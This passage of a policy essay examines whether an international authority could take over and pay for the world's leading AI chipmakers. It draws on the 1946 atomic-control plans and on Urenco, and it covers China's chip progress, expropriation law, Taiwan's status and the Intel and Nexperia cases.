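An international body can take over chip production only while a few companies control it, and negotiating a treaty and acquiring the plants would take years. The Americans who planned international control of the atomic bomb also had to act before the American monopoly ended, and their forecasts of how long it would last ranged from three years to twenty.

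In a September 1944 memorandum, the science advisers Bush and Conant made the shortest forecast, that any country with good scientific and technical resources could reach the American position in three or four years. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* predicted that the situation would change "profoundly" within five to twenty years, a range wide enough to cover the experts' disagreements.

General Groves expected the Soviet Union to need about twenty years to build an atomic bomb. The United States and Britain had bought up most of the rich uranium ore then known, much of it from the Belgian Congo, and Groves believed that the Soviet Union had little of its own. He also doubted that Soviet factories could match the precision of the American companies that had equipped Oak Ridge and Hanford.

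The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, about three years and five months after the Acheson–Lilienthal report and sooner than the low end of the report's estimated range. The test came nearly five years after Bush and Conant's memorandum, but only four years after Stalin started his crash programme.

Groves was wrong about uranium because he thought mainly about rich ore. The Soviet Union took uranium from Czechoslovakia and eastern Germany and mined poor ore in Central Asia at a cost that no private company would have accepted. He was also wrong about industry, because a country with many backward factories could still build a few good ones if its government gave them first claim on scientists, metals and labour, including prison labour.

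Espionage also helped the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave it a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, which it copied closely for its first bomb. The historian David Holloway thinks the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying. Groves would still have been wrong by more than a decade, so spying accounts for less of his error than uranium and industry do.

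### Who makes the leading chips in late 2026

TSMC took 72.5 per cent of the world's foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Samsung took 5.9 per cent and SMIC, China's largest foundry, 5.4 per cent. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research company IDC, expects TSMC to have 44 per cent of a broader market that includes companies making their own chips. Both TSMC figures cover old and new processes.

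TSMC's share of AI chips is higher. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million accelerators in 2026, equal in computing power to 23 million of its older H100s. Huawei will produce about 1.5 million, equal to 880,000 H100s. TSMC makes nearly all of Nvidia's processors, so it accounts for roughly 96 per cent of the two companies' combined computing power.

Intel and Samsung are closer to TSMC in technology than in sales. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) reports that both had 2 nm-class chips on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC did. But these were laptop and phone processors, which are much smaller and easier to make than AI processors. Samsung's new plant in Taylor, Texas, should begin volume production of Tesla's AI5 chip in the second half of 2027, according to Forkast.

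Three companies still make nearly all high-bandwidth memory, and ASML is still the only commercial supplier of EUV machines. ASML also has an estimated 98.7 per cent of the market for immersion lithography, the most advanced method that does not use EUV light, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026).

Many of the new plants outside East Asia belong to the same few companies. TSMC has made 4 nm chips in Arizona since late 2024, and Intel uses EUV machines in Ireland. TSMC's joint venture in Dresden is designed for older processes and will not make leading AI processors. With these plants, an authority would have to deal with more host governments but the same owners.

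Two projects would add new owners of chip plants. Rapidus, a Japanese company with government backing, plans to start volume production at 2 nm in 2027 using technology from IBM. In Texas, Tesla and SpaceX are building Terafab, which will make processors and memory and package them in one facility. Its designers want it to produce more than a terawatt of computing capacity a year (Fortune, 2026). At about 1,000 watts per accelerator, that would mean a billion accelerators, some 170 times Nvidia's output in 2026. *Tesla, SpaceX bet big on Terafab* (Peddie) reports that a smaller first phase will cost $16.8 billion and that Terafab licenses Intel's process.

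Neither project would end the opportunity for a takeover, because both depend on ASML's machines and another company's technology, and both are in countries that already cooperate on export controls. The opportunity would end if a rival state could make enough accelerators without outside suppliers, because it could then stay out of the authority and keep making them. China is the only state close to being able to do this.

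### China's processors and memory

SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin accelerator. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold lead until 2030, because SMIC has no EUV machines and its next process, N+4, should be only about 20 per cent denser.

TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) examined a Huawei phone processor made on N+3 and found it to be of production quality. But TechInsights judged the process unsuitable for data-centre chips, because they are much larger and too few of them would work. If defects fall at random across a wafer, the share of good dies is roughly

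yield = e^(−*DA*)

where *D* is the number of defects per unit of area and *A* is the area of one die. Epoch AI takes a 137-square-millimetre phone processor and assumes that 70 per cent of them work. With the same density of defects, only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work.

Huawei has partly avoided the problem by making its dies smaller. Its leading accelerator of 2025, the Ascend 910C, had two processor dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and the Ascend 950 has two of about 400. On Epoch AI's assumption, the change raises the yield from about 18 to 35 per cent. A wafer would then supply about 50 good dies. The 1.07 million Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would therefore require about 3,500 wafers a month.

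China probably has several times that capacity. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites a Nikkei report that the country makes fewer than 20,000 wafers of such advanced chips, presumably per month. The government wants 100,000 within one to two years and, according to some of Nikkei's sources, another 500,000 by 2030. SemiAnalysis had earlier forecast 60,000 a month for SMIC alone in 2026. Some of these wafers go to phone processors, but even if the lower figure is right, Huawei could triple its wafer use without exceeding the total.

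Memory is the tighter limit. Epoch AI breaks down Huawei's expected 2026 output by memory source, though it warns that the exact mix is uncertain and its smuggling figures are speculative.

| Memory | Accelerators in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Slower memory in place of high-bandwidth memory | 750,000 | Probably CXMT, China's largest memory maker |
| High-bandwidth memory obtained by the end of 2025 | 430,000 | Foreign stock, which should run out in 2026 |
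| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 | CXMT and the smaller XMC |
| High-bandwidth memory smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | Foreign suppliers |

CXMT was using about 5,000 wafers a month for high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis figures cited by Epoch AI project a rise to 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output would stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028, partly because Nvidia's accelerators are improving faster. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei makes the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028.

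Epoch AI concludes that Huawei is unlikely to catch up this decade. That seems right, but a rival could escape an authority's control without catching up. The Soviet Union ended the atomic monopoly with a single test, when the United States already had well over a hundred bombs.

The Ascend 950 has about half the H100's arithmetic performance, so the 240,000 accelerators with Chinese high-bandwidth memory equal about 120,000 H100s, enough for one large training cluster. The 750,000 with slower memory would add the equivalent of about 375,000 more, but Huawei designed that version for running models rather than training them.

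Huawei's software is a further handicap. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, with Huawei's engineers on hand, but could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia chips.

### China's lithography machines

All of China's advanced chips still come from fabs that use ASML machines. To make its chip industry independent, China would have to replace those machines as they wear out and do without ASML's parts and engineers.

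Chinese companies have made more progress with other equipment. Tom's Hardware reports that domestic suppliers won 35 per cent of Chinese fabs' equipment purchases in 2025, up from about 10 per cent three years earlier. In lithography their share was only 18 per cent, mostly in machines for older chips and packaging.

Reuters' *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (July 2026) identified the state-owned company Aishengna as the maker of China's first mass-produced immersion machines. (DUV, or deep ultraviolet, is the light chipmakers used before EUV.) Aishengna planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML typically delivers around 130 a year. Aishengna's first machines will go to SMIC and two other chipmakers for testing. The *Financial Times* compared an earlier prototype with an ASML model from 2008. Many critical parts come from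 Japan, and delays there have limited output.

These machines may matter more to an authority than a Chinese EUV machine would. If Aishengna's machines can reliably handle the repeated exposures that SMIC's 7 nm-class chips require, China could keep making accelerators like today's without ASML or EUV. J.P. Morgan's analysts cautioned that making a few machines is very different from making ones that stay accurate over thousands of wafers.

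China also has a prototype EUV machine, which Reuters revealed in December 2025. A team in Shenzhen finished it early that year. It could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. According to Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025), former ASML engineers built it under false names, with parts from older ASML machines. StratNews Global's *China's 'Manhattan Project' Targets Semiconductors* adds that Huawei coordinates the project and that precision optics remain a major obstacle. TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* reports that the government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but that people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic.

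Progress since then has been limited. In August 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that the prototype had still not exposed a wafer. It also reported that a separate light source at the Harbin Institute of Technology had reached about 100 watts, compared with roughly 600 watts in ASML's production machines. In October the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed another light source, which it said used 90 per cent domestic parts. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) puts that source three to five years from mass production.

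Jo (2026) reports in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* that experts doubt China can develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suggests that China's announcements of progress may be meant to persuade the United States and its allies that export controls are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University adds that state-backed projects need results to show their funders.

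Groves's mistake is a reason to be careful with forecasts that rely on commercial viability. A lithography machine with a weaker light source prints fewer wafers an hour, but a government could make up for that by building more machines. The machines must also place patterns within a few nanometres of the right position on wafer after wafer, whereas a bomb has to work only once, and engineers can't learn to polish the mirrors from stolen drawings. Limited EUV production in the early 2030s is plausible, though 2028 looks too early.

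### How long a treaty and takeover would take

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* does not estimate how long negotiating a charter would take. It predicts that the Authority would then need "a period of years" to become more or less fully operational.

The UNAEC negotiated for three years without agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency is a more encouraging precedent. President Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953, and its statute took effect in July 1957, a little over three and a half years later. It took that long even though the agency did not have to acquire anyone's factories.

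The table assumes that talks on a chip authority begin in January 2027 and go at the same pace, and that acquiring the first fabs takes two years. Two years is a guess, and disputes over price could easily make it longer.

| Date | The chip authority | Chinese plans and outside forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Talks begin | Aishengna plans about 20 immersion machines |
| 2028 | Talks continue | Official target for the first chips from the EUV prototype; CXMT uses 100,000 wafers a month for high-bandwidth memory |
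| 2030 | The charter takes effect in the second half of the year | More realistic date for those EUV chips; first Ascend accelerator with stacked processor dies |
| 2031–2032 | The authority acquires its first fabs | Huawei aims to match the transistor density of a 1.4 nm process by stacking dies |
| After 2036 | Full operation | Earliest viable Chinese EUV machine, if the experts Jo cites are right |

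On this schedule, TSMC and its suppliers would probably still make most of the world's best chips when the authority took over. But by then China could be making millions of H100-equivalents a year, increasingly with its own memory and equipment. An authority that excluded China might therefore be able to withhold most of the world's AI computing power for only three to five years, and a treaty could use up nearly all of that time. The deadline would be less strict if China joined and included its fabs.

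### What could change the timetable

Export controls have kept production concentrated by denying Chinese fabs the best equipment. The Dutch government has blocked sales of EUV lithography machines to China under American pressure that began in 2018. American controls on high-bandwidth memory now limit Huawei's output. Epoch AI attributes much of Huawei's disadvantage to these controls.

The controls also encourage China to replace foreign suppliers. Since the end of 2025, Chinese fabs adding capacity have had to buy at least half of the new equipment from Chinese suppliers, which guarantees customers for Aishengna even if its machines are poor. Chinese AI developers who cannot get enough Nvidia chips have to use Huawei's, and their complaints help Huawei improve its software.

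Advance notice also weakens controls, because it gives governments time to stockpile. Epoch AI estimates that China stockpiled a total of about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory in late 2024. Negotiations for a chip authority would give a government that meant to stay outside it years rather than months to prepare.

The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would go further by banning the sale of immersion machines to the main Chinese chipmakers and the servicing of those they already own. It would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt matching rules. Banning servicing as well as new sales could reduce Chinese production much sooner than a ban on new sales alone. Chinese fabs are already preparing for it by hiring outside engineers and buying parts on the grey market.

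Governments could also restrict the machines that join stacked dies, because Huawei plans to use stacking to make up for its lack of EUV. Epoch AI finds that the export controls do not cover most of this equipment. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading supplier, rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the fourth quarter, so new controls would come after many of the machines had reached China.

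American policy has been less consistent than such a strategy would require. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes how the Trump administration scrapped a broad set of chip export rules in May 2025 and later allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China with a 25 per cent tariff, while Congress worked on stricter laws. Selling H200s may slow Huawei by taking some of its customers, but it also increases the number of chips in China that no authority would control.

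Chatham House also argues that chips are not a permanent chokepoint, because developers keep finding ways to do more with less computing power. It cites DeepSeek, which released competitive models at far lower cost than its American rivals despite having fewer advanced chips. Greater efficiency would reduce how many chips a country needs to remain outside the authority, though it would not make chip production less concentrated. DeepSeek failed to train R2 on Huawei's hardware, which suggests that the quality of the chips and their software still matters.

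AI could speed up China's progress, especially in software and chip design. Google has used machine learning since about 2020 to help lay out its own accelerators, and coding systems could help Huawei fix the software that currently wastes much of its chips' capacity. Manufacturing would probably improve more slowly, because engineers test a change to a process by running wafers through hundreds of steps, which can take months. AI can help them choose better experiments but cannot make the wafers move much faster. TSMC and Nvidia would have the same tools and more computing power to run them. AI might therefore widen their lead and still help China make enough adequate chips on its own sooner.

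The authority could also shorten the period of concentration by spreading knowledge. The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants accepted that their plan would probably speed up the end of the American monopoly. They explained that even theoretical information would let a rival skip approaches that did not work and pursue several steps at once. A chip authority could release information in stages, as they proposed, starting with the production records and customers' orders it would need to allocate chips. It could leave the detailed process recipes with the existing operators until every member's plants were under its control.

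## Taking over private chipmakers and paying for them

The planners of 1946 could mostly avoid the question of payment because the US government already owned Oak Ridge and Hanford. They left the question open for mines and other private property, though *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* ranks it as only slightly less difficult than deciding where to put the plants. That August, Congress settled part of the matter for the United States with the Atomic Energy Act, which made all fissile material in the country government property and promised just compensation to previous owners, though there were hardly any.

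A chip authority would have to buy some of the most valuable companies in the world. TSMC's US-listed shares traded at $372.63 on 2 December 2026 (Moadel, *Taiwan Semiconductor Is Up 24% This Year but It's Lagging Behind Intel*, 2026), which values the whole company at about $1.93 trillion. It had been worth a record $2.5 trillion in early October (每日经济新闻, *台积电股价下跌2.2% 总市值跌破1.9万亿美元*, 2026). The fall was part of a wider drop in chip shares. TSMC lost 20 per cent in the five days to 20 November alone, before recovering (AktienCheck, *TSMC Aktie*, 2026).

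TSMC's business kept growing while its shares fell. 金融界's *台积电第三季度净利润创新高，2026年全年美元营收同比增速预期上调至约44%* (2026) puts its net profit for the third quarter at NT$763 billion, or about $24 billion, up 68.7 per cent from a year earlier. The company plans to spend $60–64 billion on plants and equipment in 2026. An authority could not save much by buying only the advanced fabs, because processes of 7 nm and below bring in 79 per cent of TSMC's wafer revenue.

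### Whether profits could pay the interest

Suppose the authority offers shareholders 30 per cent more than the market price, a fairly typical takeover premium, and borrows the whole sum at 4 per cent. The interest each year is then 1.3 × 0.04, or 5.2 per cent of the company's market value before the offer. Profits cover it only if

market value ÷ annual profit < 1 / (1.3 × 0.04) ≈ 19.2

The table applies this to TSMC and three suppliers. For TSMC, it uses the latest quarterly profit multiplied by four. For the suppliers, it uses approximate market values at the end of 2025 and the last full-year profits reported by then or soon after.

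| Company | Market value | Annual profit | Highest value at which profit covers the interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, December 2026 | $1.93 trillion | $95 billion | $1.83 trillion |
| ASML, end of 2025 | €355 billion | €9.6 billion | €185 billion |
| SK Hynix, end of 2025 | 470 trillion won | 43 trillion won | 825 trillion won |
| Micron, end of 2025 | $320 billion | $8.5 billion | $164 billion |

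TSMC narrowly fails the test because the authority would pay about $2.5 trillion for it and owe $100 billion a year in interest, against $95 billion in profit. A 5 per cent fall in the share price would close the gap. At October's record price, the interest would have been $130 billion. ASML fails by a wide margin because its share price includes growth that investors still expect. SK Hynix passes easily on its 2025 profit, but it lost about 9 trillion won in 2023, and lenders would want to know who would pay the interest in such a year. Samsung, the third memory maker, also makes phones and televisions, so the authority would have to separate the memory plants from the rest.

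Paying only the interest would leave the debt itself unpaid. Repaying the TSMC loan over 30 years would take about $145 billion a year. TSMC also relies on its profits to build new fabs. If all those profits went to lenders, the company would have to fund its $60–64 billion of capital spending from depreciation (the annual charge for wear on existing plants, which uses no cash) and further borrowing. Memory plants are expensive too, and Micron spent nearly $14 billion on capital projects in its 2025 financial year.

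The profits also depend on the AI boom. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, brings in 68 per cent of TSMC's revenue. If profits fell back to their level of a year earlier, they would cover only about three-fifths of the interest. This would give the authority a conflict of interest, because capping AI chip production for safety would reduce the income it needed to pay its creditors. Governments that had guaranteed the debt would also have a reason to oppose the cap.

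The authority could raise prices instead. TSMC's revenue is running at about $187 billion a year, so a price increase of about 27 per cent would cover the difference between its profit and the $145 billion, if customers bought as much as before. Processors make up a small part of an accelerator's component cost, so even a much higher price for them would make the finished unit only modestly more expensive. AI companies would in effect pay for the takeover through a tax on computing power, and so would phone makers, unless the authority charged them less.

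The authority could exchange its own bonds for TSMC's shares instead of raising $2.5 trillion in cash. Britain paid this way when it nationalised the Bank of England in 1946, giving shareholders government bonds that paid the same income as their old dividends. The authority would still owe interest on its bonds, and an interest rate of 4 per cent is realistic only if rich governments back them. At 5 per cent, the highest multiple the authority could afford falls from 19.2 to 15.4.

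### What the law would require

International law allows a state to expropriate foreign property (take it without the owner's consent) if it acts for a public purpose, does not discriminate, follows due process and pays compensation. Preventing the misuse of a dangerous technology would almost certainly count as a public purpose, so discrimination would be a more realistic complaint. If the United States took TSMC's fabs in Arizona but left Intel's comparable ones alone, TSMC could argue that it had lost its property because it was foreign.

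Governments have argued for decades about how much they must pay for foreign-owned property they take. In 1938 Cordell Hull, the American secretary of state, told Mexico that it owed "prompt, adequate and effective" payment for land it had taken from American owners. This usually means full market value, without long delay, in money the owner can use abroad. Mexico replied that foreigners were entitled only to the same treatment as its own citizens. Many newly independent countries later took a similar view, arguing that a poor state could never afford to take control of its own resources if it had to pay market prices. The UN General Assembly chose the vaguer phrase "appropriate compensation" in 1962. In 1974, over the opposition of the United States and several other rich countries, it left disputes over compensation to the courts of the state that had taken the property.

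The critics' case is weak when the buyers are among the richest governments in the world. It is also largely out of date, because states have since signed thousands of investment treaties, most of which adopt something close to Hull's standard. These treaties typically require payment of fair market value from just before the taking became public, and many let investors bring claims before international arbitrators. An authority therefore could not announce a cap on production, wait for the shares to fall and then buy. The valuation date would matter a great deal, since TSMC's value fell by about $600 billion between early October and mid-November 2026.

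Fair market value need not include a takeover premium, so expropriation could be cheaper than a friendly offer. Without the 30 per cent premium, the affordable multiple rises to 25, and TSMC's profit would exceed the interest by about $18 billion a year. But the authority would probably lose goodwill among the engineers it needed to keep if it forced the purchase.

Regulation can be cheaper still. In 2016 arbitrators rejected a claim by the tobacco company Philip Morris that Uruguay's packaging rules had expropriated its brands, partly because a state may protect public health without compensating everyone who loses money as a result. By the same reasoning, a government could probably limit AI chip production without compensating chipmakers, but it could hardly justify taking over a fab without payment and continuing to sell the chips.

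Egypt's seizure of the Suez Canal Company in 1956 is a useful precedent, because that company also had mostly foreign shareholders and ran something the world economy depended on. Egypt promised the shareholders the closing price on the Paris stock exchange from the day before the seizure. Britain and France, with Israel, still invaded Egypt over who controlled the canal. In 1958 Egypt agreed to pay 28.3 million Egyptian pounds in instalments, and the company kept its assets abroad.

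National constitutions add further conditions.

| Host | Companies | Constitutional rule |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | TSMC | Protects property, but says monopolies should in principle be under public operation |
| Netherlands | ASML | Expropriation only in the public interest, under statute, with full compensation assured beforehand |
| South Korea | Samsung, SK Hynix | Just compensation; nationalisation only under statute, for urgent needs of defence or the economy |
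| United States | Micron, Intel, TSMC's Arizona fabs | Taking only for public use, with just compensation |

None of these rules forbids a takeover, but each host would need its legislature to agree. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the seizure of American steel mills to avert a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without authority from Congress.

### Who could consent for Taiwan

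In 1946 the government that now sits in Taipei held China's seat on the UNAEC. It lost China's seat in the United Nations in 1971, when the General Assembly recognised the government in Beijing as China's only representative, and only about a dozen states now have formal relations with Taipei. This complicates any treaty that would transfer TSMC. Beijing claims the right to sign on Taiwan's behalf, but Taipei controls the fabs there. China would almost certainly refuse to join a treaty that admitted Taiwan as a state.

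Diplomats have found ways around Taiwan's disputed statehood before. Taiwan belongs to the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory", a category that does not require statehood. The International Atomic Energy Agency still inspects Taiwan's nuclear material under agreements that date from 1971 or earlier, one of which includes the United States as a third party. The founders of a chip authority could copy these arrangements and add a clause saying that nothing in the agreement affects anyone's claim to the island, much as the Antarctic Treaty sets aside claims to Antarctica. Still, handing over the island's most important company would be a much bigger step than admitting inspectors.

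The authority could instead avoid a treaty with Taiwan by buying TSMC's shares, roughly 70 per cent of which belong to foreign investors. It could do this as an international corporation, a form the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants thought their Authority might take. Taiwan's government would still have to approve the purchase, and its law restricts investment from mainland China, including investment through companies elsewhere. If China were a part-owner of the authority, Taiwan would have to relax those rules for the buyer its voters would trust least.

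The legal obstacles look manageable if Taipei wants to sell, and nearly insurmountable if it does not. Beijing could sign an agreement, but it could not hand over a working fab. If Taipei expropriated the plants, foreign owners would also bring claims. A commercial treaty of November 1946, which the United States kept in force after closing its embassy in Taipei in 1979, promises American owners prompt payment of just and effective compensation.

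### What happened at Intel and Nexperia

The United States acquired about 10 per cent of Intel in August 2025 without spending any new money, by exchanging $8.9 billion in grants that Intel had already won for 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each. According to court documents described in *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026), a Commerce Department lawyer warned Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The board's minutes described the economic terms as unattractive, and the directors approved the deal two days later. One shareholder has sued, alleging extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the board negotiated and won improvements, including immediate release of the grants. A judge will hear the case on 10 December 2026.

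The stake has been a good but volatile investment. *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning for Anyone* (Phillips, 2026) values it at about $61 billion at Intel's record close in June 2026 and about $24 billion on 6 November. Even the lower figure is 2.75 times what the government gave up. But the stake brought little formal control. Under the terms Intel announced, the government has no board seat and votes with the board on most matters. Its real influence came from holding the grants and being able to make trouble for the company, and an international authority would have neither advantage.

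The Dutch government took control of the chipmaker Nexperia without buying it. Nexperia is based in the Netherlands, belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech, and makes simple chips that carmakers use in enormous numbers. In September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, fearing that Nexperia's chief executive was moving technology and production abroad, invoked a 1952 law that let him block or reverse the company's decisions. A week later an Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive and placed Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under independent management. China responded by stopping exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, which packages most of its chips, and car factories began to run short of them. The minister suspended his order that November, but the court's measures remained in place.

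A year later the company had split in practice. The court-appointed officials say that Wingtech now controls the Chinese subsidiaries, while Nexperia adds capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines (Evertiq, *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*, 2026). On 11 November 2026 the Dutch court let the officials look for new investors and barred Wingtech from interfering, with fines that Wingtech puts at up to €300 million. Wingtech calls the officials' plans "expropriation" and argues that the ruling has no legal effect in China.

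Chinese courts have sided with Wingtech. One froze Nexperia's shareholdings in five Chinese subsidiaries, worth about €274 million, in a lawsuit in which Wingtech wants 8 billion yuan in damages, according to Evertiq's *Chinese court freezes Nexperia assets worth €270 million* (2026). Nexperia is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and others for allegedly setting up a rival supply chain, according to *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (Li, 2026). Wingtech's shares lost more than 70 per cent of their value in 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*. Nexperia's interim chief executive still thinks the company could reunite with its China operations, TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations* (2026) reports.

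The Dutch intervention may have kept some technology in Europe, but it broke up the company it was meant to protect. A chip authority could have the same problem on a larger scale. SK Hynix makes a large share of its ordinary memory in Wuxi, China, Samsung has a big memory plant in Xi'an, and TSMC has a fab in Nanjing that uses older processes. If China opposed the takeover, transferring shares in Seoul or Taipei would not give the authority control of those plants.

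### Cheaper ways to gain control

An authority that could not afford to buy the chipmakers, or could not get permission to, would have several less drastic options. The table uses TSMC as the example.

| Route | Approximate cost | What it would allow | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent stake | $193 billion | Votes, and perhaps a board seat | Power to direct production |
| Golden share | Little, if the host grants it | Vetoes over listed decisions | Power to order anything done |
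| Buying all AI output | Up to $127 billion a year, mostly recovered by resale | Deciding who gets the chips | Control inside the fab |
| Compulsory licence | Royalties | Use of patents elsewhere | Unpatented know-how |
| New plants | Tens of billions of dollars each | Full control of those plants | Everyone else's plants |

A minority stake is the easiest option to arrange and probably the least useful. Taiwan's government owns about 6 per cent of TSMC through its National Development Fund, but TSMC's managers decide which customers get wafers.

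A compulsory licence lets someone use a patent without the owner's consent. World trade rules restrict these licences more tightly for semiconductor technology, allowing them only for public non-commercial use or to correct anti-competitive conduct. An authority that sold chips would struggle to show that its use was non-commercial. Even with a licence, it would still need the engineers' know-how.

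If the authority built new plants, it would not have to compensate existing owners. The $2.5 trillion needed to buy TSMC would pay for about 40 years of the company's capital spending at the 2026 rate. But the authority's fabs would only add to the world's supply of AI chips unless governments also restricted production elsewhere. It would also probably have to license a process from TSMC, Samsung or Intel to get started.

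A golden share gives its holder a veto over certain company decisions, however small the stake. The United States obtained one in 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy US Steel, and can use it to stop US Steel from closing plants or moving production abroad. An authority with a golden share in TSMC could veto a new fab or a sale to a customer outside the agreement. A golden share in an EU company would need careful drafting, because the EU's highest court ruled in 2006 that the Dutch state's special shares in two former state companies unlawfully restricted the movement of capital.

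Buying all the AI chips comes closest to giving the authority the control it needs over where they go. It resembles the American position on uranium in July 1946, which was to own the ore but not the mines. Because Nvidia, Google and others own the designs, the authority would have to buy finished accelerators from them at prices that include their profit margins, and host governments would have to ban sales to anyone else. Companies such as Google, which use most of their own chips, would object strongly. But the authority could recover most of its outlay within months by leasing or reselling the chips. Combined with a golden share to control expansion, this looks like a better first step than a $2.5 trillion takeover, provided that inspectors can check that no chips bypass the authority.

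## Running a jointly owned plant: the lessons of URENCO and Eurodif

Several governments would have to run a chip authority's plants together as a business, however the authority acquired them. The Atomic Development Authority never reached that stage, but two multinational companies, Urenco and Eurodif, later did. Their business was uranium enrichment, which the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants had considered one of the most dangerous activities. Urenco has plants in several countries and shares its technology among three governments. Eurodif had a single plant in France, and its foreign shareholders were entitled to enriched uranium but had no access to the technology.

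The founders of both companies wanted a European supply of reactor fuel at a competitive price. The IAEA's *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005) says that neither company was explicitly meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, although both helped. Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's director general, had asked the report's expert group in 2004 how countries might share fuel plants instead of each building its own.

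### Urenco and its Joint Committee

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed the Treaty of Almelo in March 1970. All three were developing gas centrifuges, but none could enrich uranium at a competitive price if it served only its own power stations. They also had a political motive, because an enrichment plant on German soil was sensitive at the time. The first German-owned capacity was therefore built in the Netherlands, under joint Dutch and German ownership and with an international staff. The British and Dutch governments now own a third of Urenco each, and two German utilities own the rest.

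The treaty, published by the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office as *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), puts a Joint Committee of the three governments above the company. Each government has one vote, and every decision must be unanimous. The committee decides on safeguards, secrecy, exports of technology and the sites of major plants, and the company must carry out its directives. Managers handle commercial matters. The IAEA group thought this separation worked well and found that it had never disrupted operations.

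The unanimity rule causes little trouble at Urenco because the committee mostly decides whether to permit something. If one government objects to an export, the technology stays where it is. By contrast, the veto that Baruch opposed in 1946 could have shielded a country that had broken the rules. The Treaty of Almelo has a milder form of that weakness, because one member can block a decision about safeguards and can keep a dispute between the other two out of arbitration by objecting on security grounds.

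The three governments also gave up the right to compete with their own company. None of them may use centrifuge enrichment commercially outside it, and a government that wants to start new commercial research must first offer the project to the company and wait up to four months for an answer. In return, the company must try to meet every order from customers in the member countries, even if this means building new capacity. If the company is short of money, a member can compel it to build by paying the shortfall. A chip authority that wanted to cap production could not copy these supply rules, because they require the company to expand when demand grows.

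Merging the three programmes took more than twenty years. The partners had planned to choose one centrifuge design, but each had already spent heavily on its own design, and in 1974 they agreed to continue separately. They had also planned to own every plant equally. When they disagreed about how fast to expand and how to sell the output, they let the host country's share rise to two-thirds and later to 90 per cent. Urenco did not reorganise as a single international business until 1993, when it put plant design in Britain, centrifuge manufacture in the Netherlands and research in Germany.

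That division of labour makes it hard to leave. Any member has been able to withdraw on a year's notice since 1981, though none has. A member that left could probably go on running the plant on its territory, but the IAEA group expected it to have great difficulty making centrifuges for new capacity and rebuilding its own research. The rules on secrecy and safeguards would also continue to bind it until the parties agreed on replacements.

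### What Khan took from Almelo

Urenco's technology nevertheless reached several countries that its owners would never have approved. In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a Dutch engineering firm that did research for Urenco's Dutch partner. In 1974 he spent about two weeks at the Almelo plant translating documents on an advanced German centrifuge. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and a good knowledge of which European companies made the parts. Pakistan was enriching uranium for weapons within about a decade, and Khan's network later supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

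Khan worked for a subcontractor and was not a citizen of any member country, so the Joint Committee's voting rules did not affect what he did. But the partnership increased what he could steal. He saw a German design in a Dutch plant because the partners were pooling their work and needed a translator. Klaus Fuchs, who gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb, also came to Los Alamos with a team from an ally, Britain. National programmes leak too. Theodore Hall, an American physicist at Los Alamos, passed secrets to the Soviet Union independently of Fuchs. Sharing among friendly governments increases the number of people and offices that must be trustworthy, and a lapse by any one of them can be enough for a theft.

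A thief would get less from a fab than from an enrichment plant. Khan's list of suppliers was valuable because European companies were willing to sell Pakistan the parts. Someone who stole TSMC's process recipes would still need EUV machines, which export controls keep from China. Losing experienced people may do more harm than losing documents. Liang Mong-song, a senior researcher at TSMC, moved to Samsung and later became joint chief executive of SMIC, which went on to produce 7 nm chips without EUV.

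### Black boxes for the United States and France

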